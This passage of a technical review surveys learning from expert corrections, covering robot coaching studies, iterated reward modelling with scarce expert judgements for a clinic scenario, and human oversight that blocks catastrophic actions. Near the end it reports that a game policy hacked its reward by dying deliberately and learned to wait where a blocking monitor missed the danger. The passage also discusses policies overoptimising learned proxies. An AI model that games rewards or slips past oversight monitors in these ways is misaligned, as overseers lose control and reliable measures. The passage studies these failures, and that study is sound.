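Robots provide the most direct evidence on coaching. Experts can correct a robot while it is acting, as when a sonographer takes hold of its probe, and researchers can often measure success without an expert's opinion, for example by checking whether a plug went into its socket. However, most of these studies take the reward from another source and use the corrections to change the policy directly. They therefore test whether coaching speeds up learning, and provide much less evidence about what happens when a policy optimises a reward model fitted to corrections.

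### The robotic sonographer

An ultrasound probe gives a clear picture only within a narrow range of positions, angles and forces. Raina and colleagues had a robot arm search for that range on phantoms, which are artificial models of a bladder. At each step, the policy sets the probe's position and angles and how hard it presses. A neural network trained to judge ultrasound images rates the result q from 1 to 5, or 0 if the probe presses too lightly, and the robot receives

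r = 10 · [q = 5] + q/5,

where the bracket is 1 for a top-rated image and 0 otherwise. A top-rated image earns 11 points and an image rated 4 earns only 0.8. A robot that explores on its own seldom finds the first kind, so it spends most of its time where every reward is small.

The expert's corrections enter the training as follows.

1. The robot pauses, and the expert presses a button on its wrist and pushes the probe towards a better path. The session ends when the network rates the image 4 or higher.
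2. The software spreads the push over the neighbouring stretch of the path, choosing the smoothest possible change.
3. The robot follows the corrected path and stores what it observes there.
4. The reward becomes a weighted sum of the image score, a small coach reward for states on the corrected path, and a penalty for abrupt changes in position or force.
5. The software fits a simple policy to the corrected movements, and a KL penalty pulls the robot's policy towards it.

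Raina and colleagues trained one policy without coaching and three with coaching at different intervals. They ran each policy for ten trials of up to 50 steps and counted the images rated 4 or higher. The table gives means and standard deviations. The second phantom is a variant of the first with an added layer of gel.

| Coaching | Good images, first phantom | Good images, second phantom | Force error, first phantom (newtons) |
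|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| Every 20,000 steps | 8.2 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.6 | 3.5 ± 1.8 |
| Every 10,000 steps | 15.3 ± 4.1 | 12.3 ± 2.4 | 2.5 ± 0.8 |
| Every 5,000 steps | 21.5 ± 2.3 | 16.2 ± 2.9 | 0.7 ± 0.3 |

The paper's headline figures are 74.5% more high-quality images and 25% faster learning, and both understate the difference. Raina and colleagues calculated the first by dividing the gain by the coached result instead of the uncoached one. An increase from 2.1 to 8.2 is nearly fourfold. The second compares a coached policy that converged after about 150,000 steps with an uncoached one that still hadn't converged at the limit of 200,000 steps, or about eight hours. With coaching every 5,000 steps, the policy converged after 100,000.

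These schedules imply only about 7, 12 and 20 coaching sessions. The paper doesn't give the length of the sessions or the number and qualifications of the experts.

The uncoached policy was a very weak baseline, though. Its best position was 3.2 cm off target in a search area of 10 by 6 cm, about what a random guess would give if the target lay in the middle. A few pushes from someone who knows where the bladder is would help any such policy. The experts could also have recorded some demonstrations before training began, but Raina and colleagues leave demonstrations to future work. Their study is therefore good evidence that expert help is valuable, but it doesn't show that helping during training is better than helping beforehand. The error bars describe repeated trials of a single trained policy, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. Still, the results improve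 with each increase in coaching on both phantoms, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

A harder problem is that the main reward is a learned proxy. The same network scores the images, determines when a coaching session ends and counts the good images at the end. If it scored a certain kind of blurred image too highly, a coaching session could end on one, the policy could learn to produce more of them, and the final count would include them as successes. As a separate check, Raina and colleagues measured errors in position, angle and force against known correct values. These errors fell too, so the robot did get closer to the right place. But no sonographer judged the final images, and a phantom, unlike a patient, doesn't breathe or flinch when the probe presses too hard.

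### Learning from takeovers and from their absence

A driving instructor who leaves the wheel alone is also giving feedback. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, built a method on this idea in 2020, called Expert Intervention Learning. The policy gives every possible action a cost Q and takes the cheapest. Whenever the expert takes over, the software sorts the recording into parts and adds a penalty for each part that the costs don't fit:

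| Part of the drive | What the software assumes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's driving, up to shortly before the takeover | Good enough | max(0, Q − B) |
| Robot's last 15 steps before the takeover | Bad | max(0, B − Q) |
| Expert's driving | Each action a beats every alternative a′ | Σ max(0, Q(a) − Q(a′)) |

B is a fixed threshold that separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones. Suppose a car drives for 40 steps before the instructor grabs the wheel. The first 25 steps count as good enough, even if the instructor would have steered a little differently, and the last 15 count as bad because the car was already heading for trouble. This method comes closer to the full loop than most robot studies, since the scores come entirely from the expert's behaviour and the policy chooses whatever scores best.

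Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a right turn around a sharp corner. Training started with very bad settings and one example drive. The policy consistently avoided collisions after 1,120 samples, of which 311 (about one minute) were expert control. Plain imitation of complete drives hadn't achieved this after 1,680 samples. But HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger that imitates the takeovers and ignores the rest of the drive, needed only 560 samples, of which 223 were expert control.

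On the real car, Expert Intervention Learning, which also learns from the times when the expert doesn't intervene, took more of the expert's time than HG-DAgger but made the car drive more smoothly. HG-DAgger's training data consisted largely of emergency recoveries, and the car learned to weave. Its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human's, while the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning was about a fifth jerkier than the human. In simulation, where a program with fixed preferences stood in for the expert, Expert Intervention Learning needed the fewest samples by either count.

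One minute is also less surprising because the car had little to learn. It already had a map and a planner that offered 64 manoeuvres. It scored each manoeuvre by a weighted sum of five features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it only had to learn the five weights from the expert, and only for one corner.

The theory behind the method suggests that an emergency-stop button could provide enough signal, because the software can learn the boundary between good and bad behavior from the timing of the stops alone. However, Spencer and colleagues show that a policy trained only on recoveries can become excellent at recovering while remaining arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

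All of this depends on an attentive coach. Spencer and colleagues say the approach works when the expert is consistent. A car about to hit a wall is hard to overlook, but faults in text are much easier to miss, as the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies showed.

### Two flawed signals

If neither the reward nor the coach is reliable, it may still help to have both. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, start from the idea that the two are usually wrong in different situations. Their method, ICoPro, repeats three phases:

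1. The policy drives or plays, and a person looks at short recorded clips. In each clip, the person can replace one action with a better one, or leave the clip alone.
2. The policy learns to prefer the corrected actions.
3. The policy trains on the proxy reward, with a penalty for departing from the corrections. In situations that nobody has labelled, a similar penalty keeps it near the choices of a recent copy of itself, which makes training more stable.

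The penalty for a corrected situation is

max over a of [Q(a) + l(a)] − Q(a*),

where a* is the coach's action, Q is the estimated future reward (so higher is better here), and l(a) is zero for the coach's action and a fixed margin for any other. Suppose the policy values accelerating at 2.5 and braking at 2.0, the margin is 0.5 and the coach chooses braking. The penalty is 2.5 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 1.0, and it disappears only when braking leads by at least 0.5. Learning from the proxy reward then spreads this preference to the situations that lead up to the corrected one.

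In one of the highway simulations, the proxy reward only penalised crashes, so the car had to learn from the corrections to overtake and keep up its speed. The reward also compensates for bad corrections, since a careless correction that leads to crashes is penalised and loses influence. The benefit of combining the two would disappear if the coach and the reward had the same flaw, for instance if neither accounted for cyclists.

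Most of the experiments used trained programs as coaches and labelled at most 1% of the steps. These are average scores in four Atari games with the larger number of corrections:

| Learning signal | Boxing | Frostbite | Hero | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 2 | 2,766 | 19,414 | 1,774 |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 25 | 3,207 | 13,259 | 3,052 |
| Both (ICoPro) | 62 | 4,818 | 23,344 | 3,188 |
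| The simulated coach itself | 66 | 5,648 | 26,866 | 3,540 |

The combination did best in each of these games, narrowly in Ms. Pac-Man and by a wide margin in Boxing. However, the Atari coaches had learned from the same reward that served as the proxy, so these results show that corrections reduce practice time, but not that they can fix a wrong reward. The highway tests are better evidence that they can, because the coach there had learned from a different reward. ICoPro reached roughly the coach's level with several faulty proxies, while training on the proxies alone gave unstable results.

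Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the corrections with random actions. Performance held up well when fewer than a quarter were random. When half were random, the policy could do much better than its coach. Random mistakes do the least harm, so the tests with weaker coaches are more informative. These coaches were bad at judging both when to correct and what to do, but ICoPro still outperformed them in most cases.

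Finally, people supplied 500 corrections. On the highway, the policy crashed in 22% of episodes, against 41% for a policy that only imitated the same corrections, and it drove slightly faster. In the video game Pong, it scored 7.8, against −11.3 for the imitating policy. The reward made up for the small number of human labels. The experiment compared training methods, and neither driving policy was safe enough for real roads.

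### Robots that practise with an operator standing by

When a robot that learns only from demonstrations makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation that no demonstration covered, makes a larger mistake, and so on. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), an announcement by a robotics company, gives this as the reason for coaching, since corrections cover the situations that the robot gets itself into. The company adds that the problem is smaller for systems with a static output, such as language models. A nurse who edits single replies should therefore expect less of this benefit.

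*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-controlled evidence. It describes HIL-SERL, a system used to teach robot arms tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a car dashboard. An operator first spends about five minutes recording images of success and failure. The engineers train a classifier on these images and use its output as the reward. After 20 to 30 demonstrations, the robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The software stores the operator's actions alongside the demonstrations, which make up half of every training batch, so the policy is trained on the corrections more often than on its own attempts.

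The robots succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Policies that imitated the human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, although they had about as many corrections on most tasks, and they took nearly twice as long per attempt. (A perfect score in 100 trials still leaves room for a true failure rate of up to about 3%.)

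Luo and colleagues also removed the corrections and gave the same algorithm 200 demonstrations instead. The robot then inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard. At least on these two tasks, correcting the robot as it learned worked far better than giving it many more demonstrations beforehand, a question the ultrasound study had left open. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, the demonstrations were enough.

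If an operator takes over early and finishes the job, the software records a success, and the policy learns to overvalue the situations before the takeover, even though it would have failed on its own. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions of this kind, especially early in training. By the end of training, the operators no longer had to intervene.

Later work starts from large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe Recap, Physical Intelligence's method for improving such a model:

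1. The robot attempts the task many times, and an operator takes over in some of the attempts. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The software marks each action as positive or negative, depending on whether it improved on that prediction. It always marks the operator's corrections as positive.
4. The policy trains on everything, with the mark as an extra input. In use, the engineers set the mark to positive.

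The robot practised assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with an operator's corrections. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The robot then folded and labelled the boxes successfully about 90% of the time. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed, an operator would have spent 60 hours per round on the 360 corrected attempts.

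It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections, because the box experiment had no version without them. Two other experiments by Amin and colleagues, both without corrections, suggest that they are sometimes unnecessary. In one, robots folded T-shirts and shorts with over 90% success after one round of 300 attempts. In the other, robots stopped folding a shirt with its collar facing down after two rounds of 600 attempts, and succeeded 97% of the time.

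The difference from Luo's dashboard probably comes from the starting policy. A coach can lead a robot to its first successes when it would otherwise get no reward to learn from, but a pretrained robot that already succeeds fairly often can discover which attempts work on its own. Amin and colleagues similarly see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and help the robot explore, while the robot improves details such as speed through practice.

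Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, cut practice time by leaving the large model unchanged and training only a small policy that adjusts the large model's movements in the hardest part of a task. Success at driving a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. Corrections were optional, but an operator still had to judge every attempt and decide when the small policy should take over. The experiments used between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per task, after 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. The 15-minute figure is for plugging in an Ethernet cable, but that training took two hours in all, including time to reset the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026).

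On the Ethernet task, imitating the operators' corrections succeeded about as often as Xu and colleagues' new method, but the robot worked no faster than the people it copied. With the new method, the median attempt took 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.9 for expert operators. HIL-SERL failed to learn this task. It chooses movements one at a time, 50 times a second, and has to learn from a single reward at the end which of hundreds of choices helped. The perfect scores from 2024 therefore don't show that coaching works that well in general.

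### How good are the corrections?

Recap marks every correction as positive, which assumes the operator is always right. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they add that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

*Q-OIL* (2026) tests the assumption that a human correction is better than the action it replaces. Eight people familiar with remote robot operation supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and the researchers compared each correction with what the robot had been about to do. The human action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Every participant was also less efficient, relative to the shortest possible solution, when intervening than when demonstrating the task from the start. The percentages count trivial and serious differences equally, so the corrections may have been more useful than they suggest. But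 software that copies every correction will often replace a better action with a worse one.

Taking over a moving robot is awkward, which may explain part of this. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's at the moment of takeover can make the robot jump and behave worse afterwards. ROVE's method treats corrections as a mixture of good and bad. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses corrections to guide policy updates without copying them. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a related problem with methods that treat all steps of an attempt alike. If the attempt succeeds after a correction, these methods also give credit to the mistake that made the correction necessary.

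These findings concern people steering unfamiliar machines. A sonographer who pushes a probe by hand or a nurse who edits a sentence works much more directly, so their corrections may well be better, though none of the studies measured this.

### Expert time and unsafe actions

The amount of human effort is hard to compare, because some researchers count seconds at the controls and others count hours of training.

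| Study | What the coach corrected | Human input | Were unsafe actions during training a measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Path and force of an ultrasound probe | About 7 to 20 sessions of unstated length | No |
| Spencer and colleagues | Steering of a small car | About 1 minute at the controls | No, though collisions decided when the car had learned |
| Jiang and colleagues | Single actions in recorded clips | 500 corrections in the human test | No, only crashes after training |
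| Luo and colleagues | Movements of robot arms | 20 to 30 demonstrations and mostly 1 to 2.5 hours of supervised training | No |
| Amin and colleagues | Movements of robot arms | 360 corrected attempts per round for boxes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Movements of robot arms (optional) | 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, then supervised practice | Failed attempts in one comparison, but not danger |

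Watching takes more time than correcting. The car's expert steered for about a minute, but the training drives lasted nearly four minutes, and someone had to watch all of them. For a hospital, the relevant figure would be the hours a sonographer can't spend on anything else.

Recent work tries to reduce the amount of human intervention. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses an automated agent to decide on interventions. Across five real tasks, it reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher average success rate. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human override as a separate safety layer. Both evaluate training by the success rate and the share of human intervention, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) also measures how efficiently the robot moves.

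A falling intervention rate is a poor substitute for a count of unsafe actions, because the rate can fall when the operator grows less attentive as well as when the robot improves. Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot stalled. Operators who do this would often correct a robot that pauses harmlessly in front of a socket, but might not correct one that moves quickly towards someone's hand without pausing until it is too late to prevent an injury.

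Whether a correction can prevent harm also depends on its timing. Jiang's coaches watched recordings, so the simulated car had already crashed by the time they saw its mistake. The other coaches could step in live, but stepping in too early can slow learning. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily their simulated expert took over and found that the car learned fastest at an intermediate level. An expert who almost never intervened taught the car too little, and one who intervened at the first sign of trouble kept it from making mistakes it could have learned from. The best moment to intervene for learning may therefore come later than the safest one. With a patient under the probe, the coach would have to choose the safer moment and accept slower learning.

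## How many expert judgements does a language model need?

Judging a reply to a patient takes an expert, unlike checking whether a cable is plugged in, and reinforcement learning produces far more replies than a nurse could read. Even at a modest 64 replies per training step, she would have to score about 3,000 in the first 47 steps, and training often takes hundreds of steps. The few judgements she can make therefore have to be enough to keep the reward model accurate.

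### Training in rounds

In May 2026, two researchers published experiments on how few judgements this takes. Their expert wrote critiques instead of corrected versions, but otherwise they ran the full loop:

1. The expert critiques and scores a first batch of the policy's texts, and the researchers build a proxy reward model from these judgements.
2. The policy trains against the proxy.
3. Training stops when the expert's scores for the policy's new texts begin to fall.
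4. The expert judges a fresh batch of what the policy now writes.
5. The researchers update the proxy, and training continues.

In one setting, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, they trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to take a proposal for AI alignment research and plan the best first experiment, one that a researcher could finish in about a week.

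They report the results as the performance gap recovered,

(S_proxy − S_base) / (S_expert − S_base),

where each S is the expert's average score for a policy's texts. S_base belongs to a policy that had no expert feedback, S_expert to one trained with the expert scoring every text, and S_proxy to one trained against the proxy. If these policies scored 40, 60 and 47, the proxy would have recovered 35% of the gap. Recovering 100% means matching direct training on the expert's scores, however good or bad those stories are.

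The researchers built some proxies by putting the expert's standards in a weaker language model's prompt, as a rubric or as examples of the expert's grading. They built others by fine-tuning the model on the expert's judgements.

| Policy | Type of proxy | Gap recovered | Expert samples, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned, small budget | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
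| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned, large budget | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 | Prompted | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Even after these large savings, the number of judgements is still high for a clinic. The large budget for stories was 20,000 judgements at the start and 10,000 at each update. The smallest budget, 3,000 and 1,500, was also enough to recover the whole gap with Haiku. A middle budget of 9,000 and 4,500 did no better on stories than the smallest. The researchers mainly blame unstable training in the later rounds, which better settings might prevent.

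Fine-tuning the proxy on too few judgements made it agree less with the expert than before. The researchers estimated that the first batch needs somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 judgements, so a clinic with a few hundred critiques would have to rely on prompting. Prompting may not help much either, since with Haiku, proxies prompted with expert feedback generally did no better than one with a plain grading prompt.

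The study's main limitation is that its expert was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the research plans. Unlike a nurse, a language model can write a long critique of every text without getting tired. Haiku and its grader also come from the same company, so this expert may have been easier for the proxy to imitate than a person would be. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

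Mistakes in these tasks also had minor consequences. A weak paragraph lowers a story's score by a few points, whereas leaving out one sentence about insulin can put a patient in hospital.

### Critiques or scores?

A proxy trained on the expert's critiques alone, without any scores, recovered about 80% of the gap on the smallest story budget. Adding the scores and the expert's reasoning about them made no difference. The researchers gave a third proxy only the scores. Even with as many scores as in the largest budget, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. Each update made this proxy agree with the expert again, but they diverged after a few hundred steps.

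This suggests that a nurse reviewing a draft helps more by writing a sentence about what is wrong with it than by giving it a mark out of 100. But the proxies trained on critiques also write a critique before they score a text, while the score-only proxy produces a number directly. Some of the critique-trained proxies' advantage could come from that extra reasoning rather than from what the expert wrote.

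Two other studies help to separate these explanations, because every reward model they trained with reinforcement learning writes a critique and then chooses between two texts. If training rewards only the right choice, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces the critique that came with the guess, even if it is bad. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds a reward for making the same main arguments as a human critic. For both models tested, this consistently beat rewarding the choice alone.

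Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, stretch a small number of human critiques further. They had 12,000 comparisons with written critiques and 48,000 with only the choice. A language model turned each human critique into a list of points that a good critique should cover, and a second model learned to write such lists for the other comparisons. The reward model earns a bonus in proportion to

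q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points its critique gets right, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. With two right, one missing and one wrong, q is 4/7, or 0.57. A critique that leads to the wrong choice earns no bonus, however many points it covers. The method beat the alternatives on seven benchmarks, using two different base models.

So human critiques seem to add something beyond the benefit of reasoning before judging. But the benchmarks measure judgements of fixed texts, so they don't show how reliable a reward model remains when a policy trains against it. If the method also worked in a clinic, the nurse would need to give reasons for only about one comparison in five.

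### Choosing what the expert reads

In the May 2026 experiments, choosing the samples on which the reward model was most uncertain did not help, even though it seems sensible to send the nurse only such drafts.

Lee and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion about comparisons in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new pairs as the policy changed. They compared choosing pairs at random with a method that first picked the prompts on which the policy's replies were least predictable. The method brought no consistent gain in win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when the pairs were random. However, this was not a clean test of choosing by uncertainty, because from the unpredictable prompts the method took the pairs that the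 policy already scored furthest apart, which are hardly the most uncertain ones.

By contrast, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that a policy trained on fewer than 20,000 choices between replies matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The policy writes 16 replies to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one large shared network, predicts which of any two replies a rater would choose, and the rater compares the pair on which the predictions vary most. The rater was a reward model rather than a person, and the paper extrapolates to a million choices to claim a 1,000-fold reduction. A version that chose pairs at random but updated the policy and the ensemble after every 64 choices also beat ordinary training, so some of the tenfold reduction came from these updates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze,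 Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labelled data when uncertainty estimates guide the choice of replies.

These results may differ because a poorly chosen sample wastes more effort when experts compare replies than when they critique or edit a draft. In one of Asghari's examples, a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. If the two replies are "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", the reward model learns almost nothing from the rater's choice. A selection rule can avoid such pairs. A nurse who critiques or edits a single draft can comment on anything in it, so there is probably less to gain from choosing her drafts carefully. None of these studies tested that directly.

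### Starting again after overoptimisation

The May 2026 researchers found overoptimisation hard to reverse. With Haiku it began suddenly, and fresh judgements often barely improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. They had more success in the story setting when they discarded the policy and kept the proxy. A new policy, trained from the beginning against the proxy from the second or third round, recovered the whole gap. The proxy from the first round, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, wasn't good enough.

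Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, had found the same pattern with much smaller models and a large reward model in place of human raters. They ran four rounds, each with new comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and varied what they carried over from one round to the next. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy from its original version each time worked best. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Blending the weights of old and new policies helped on average, but the worst runs didn't recover. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

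A clinic should therefore keep the nurse's judgements of a spoiled policy even if it discards the policy. Restarting then takes computing time but none of the nurse's time.

### Turning comments into labels

In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) tested written feedback with 26 participants, mostly university students. The participants guided a simulated agent across a small grid along a path that only they could see. After each attempt, they wrote a comment such as "Go above the clock", which GPT-4o turned into labels for individual squares, with 1 for a square on the path and 0 for any other.

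The reward model is a running estimate for each square of the probability that it lies on the path,

(0.5 + number of positive labels) / (1 + number of labels).

An unlabelled square starts at 0.5. One positive label raises it to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.83. The software then finds the route with the highest total, and the participant comments on that route.

| Feedback | Perfect paths after four rounds |
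|---|---|
| Comments, after instructions on how to write them | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | 0% |
| Comparisons of two paths | 0% |
| The true label of every square visited | 25.0% |

A single comment cut the average error by 42%. At first, it helped more than the true labels did, because comments can apply to squares that the agent has never visited.

The instructions helped so much because, without them, people often referred to things that GPT-4o couldn't see. One participant told the agent to follow the gray path to the star, although the agent had to learn where that path was. This resembles the nurse's ungrounded edits, and a short list of dos and don'ts removed much of the problem. About three labels in ten were still wrong, and comparisons did slightly worse. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues ran the same comments through five language models, labels that all five produced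 were right 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one produced. Keeping only the agreed labels would take no human time, but in medicine, like the vote on physicians' corrections, it could discard the unusual comments that matter most.

The participants gave 772 pieces of feedback in sessions of about half an hour, so each piece took roughly a minute. Reading a clinical reply takes longer than looking at a path on a grid. The participants weren't experts, and in the two harder tests, with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, one of the paper's authors gave all the feedback. Still, the idea suits feedback such as a nurse's comment that the greeting is fine but the dosing advice is dangerous. Labelling sentences separately would preserve both judgements, which a single score for the draft would combine.

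### Lessons instead of a reward

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, do without a reward. Their coach is a language model, not a professional. After the policy answers a prompt x with a reply y, training goes as follows:

1. The coach model checks the reply against a rubric and writes general lessons, e, for similar tasks. For the insulin message, one might be to ask about the last injection before discussing another dose.
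2. A copy of the policy, called the teacher, receives the lessons together with the prompt, which changes the probabilities it gives to each next token.
3. Training moves the policy's own probabilities, without the lessons, towards the teacher's. It reduces the average over the tokens of KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) ), where y_<t is the part of the reply before token t.

Ye and colleagues motivate this by counting bits. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a lesson of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17,600 bits. They add that the second figure is the capacity of the text, and that the amount of useful guidance in it may be far smaller.

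Ye and colleagues compared the method with reinforcement learning on rubric scores, using two policies, two feedback models and five benchmarks. The lessons scored higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons, mostly by a few points or less, with one tie and one loss. In one analysis, reinforcement learning gained more on the training prompts and less on new ones, which suggests that the lessons led to less reward hacking. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons can't correct a biased coach model.

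One of the paper's own tests makes explanations based on bandwidth less convincing. A smaller policy scored 64.8 on new prompts before training, 67.7 after reinforcement learning and 68.6 after training with lessons. It reached 68.1 when the teacher received only the rubric and no feedback on the policy's reply, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that feedback. The lessons mattered more for preserving other abilities. Accuracy on a separate instruction-following test was 68.8% with lessons and 65.6% with the rubric alone.

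A nurse couldn't do the coach model's job as it stands. Each training step used 2,048 replies, and at five minutes per reply, one step would take her 171 hours. She could write a few dozen general lessons and let a model apply them, but nobody has tested this. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) instead trains the coach model on mathematics problems where software can check whether a lesson led to a correct second attempt. The trained coach model also gave more useful lessons for text games and instruction following. Medical questions seldom have answers that software can check.

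### A budget for 3,000 judgements

Suppose the clinic can collect 3,000 judgements and each takes five minutes, close to the 4.5 minutes that clinicians took to edit a drafted note. A nurse who spends two hours on the judgements every working day would need 250 hours, or about six months. If each judgement took her 419 seconds, the average per comparison for CH-Wang's annotators, the total would be about 350 hours.

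A reasonable plan would keep a fifth of the judgements for checking the proxy:

| Use | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First batch for training the reward model | 1,500 | 125 |
| Three updates of 300 | 900 | 75 |
| Five checks of 120 | 600 | 50 |

The size of the checks depends on how small a decline the clinic wants to notice. Assume that the nurse scores drafts from 0 to 100 and that her scores for any one policy have a standard deviation of 15. The difference between the averages of two checks then has a standard error of

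15 · √(2/120) = 1.9 points.

If engineers stop whenever the average has dropped by more than 3.2 points since the last check, they will catch a true drop of 5 points 83% of the time, but will also stop 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Catching a true drop of 2 points about as reliably would take about 700 judgements per check, so five checks would exceed the whole budget.

The drafts for each check should be a random sample of what the current policy writes, because selecting uncertain drafts would distort the average. The judgements from each check can then serve as training data for the next update. Only the last 120 must be kept out of training, so checking requires fewer extra judgements than the table suggests.

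The engineers could instead measure how closely the proxy's scores track the nurse's. But the May 2026 researchers needed about 1,000 samples to measure this cleanly, which is a third of the clinic's budget. Expert scores also sometimes fell while the correlation was positive. The engineers could add automatic tests of general ability with little extra work. Oh and colleagues trained some policies that won over 90% of comparisons judged by a weak reward model but lost more than 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

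The plan's weak point is its training data. Its 2,400 judgements are fewer than the first batch alone in the smallest fine-tuning budget the researchers tested. With two updates, that budget comes to 6,000 judgements, which take 500 hours, not counting checks. Before training a policy against either kind of proxy, a clinic with 250 hours should therefore build both a prompted and a fine-tuned one from its first batch and compare them on judgements that neither has used.

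Random checks will also miss most rare dangers, so the nurse would need to spend some of her hours on test messages designed to provoke them.

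## How safe are the systems trained this way?

A policy can hurt people during training or after release, and an evaluation can miss the harm in either case. Evidence about one of these problems is little help in judging the others. For example, a therapy chatbot that practises on simulated patients can't hurt anyone during training, but it may still ignore a real user's suicidal thoughts, and a test of ten conversations may not reveal that.

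### Blocking dangerous actions during training

Penalties alone can't make learning safe, because a penalty comes only after the dangerous action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) instead put a person between the policy and its environment. They used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as catastrophic, such as dying on the first level of Road Runner.

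1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The person lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. A replaced action also earns the policy a penalty.
3. After about 4.5 hours, a second model, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions.
4. The engineers make the Blocker cautious enough that it should miss no catastrophe, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.
5. The Blocker replaces the person for the rest of training.

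Without oversight, the policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate deaths.

Other policies received large penalties after the human phase, but nothing blocked their actions, and they kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Even after a policy had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. A clinic's policy might similarly stop warning about active insulin during later training, so the check has to stay in place after the behaviour seems learned.

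Reward hacking also occurred in Road Runner. The policy earned more points on the first level than on the second, and it could replay the first by dying at the right moment. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the policy learned to wait for its pursuer in the top corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A few careless labels had apparently caused most of the deaths, which is worrying for a clinic whose reviewers miss many errors.

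The human time needed is

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time to check one observation, N the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ the number of observations per example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But ρ was low only because the untrained policy kept trying the forbidden move. With a policy that tried it once in 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

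The safer the policy already is, the longer it takes to collect examples of its mistakes. If one draft in 300 lacked a vital insulin warning and a nurse needed a minute to check each draft, she would need 600 hours to find 120 examples, assuming she missed none.

The experiments also included only catastrophes that a last-moment action could avert, much as a nurse can stop a bad draft just before it goes out. They did not include harms with no single moment to intervene, such as a chatbot making someone more dependent on it over several weeks.

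### What has improved since 2017

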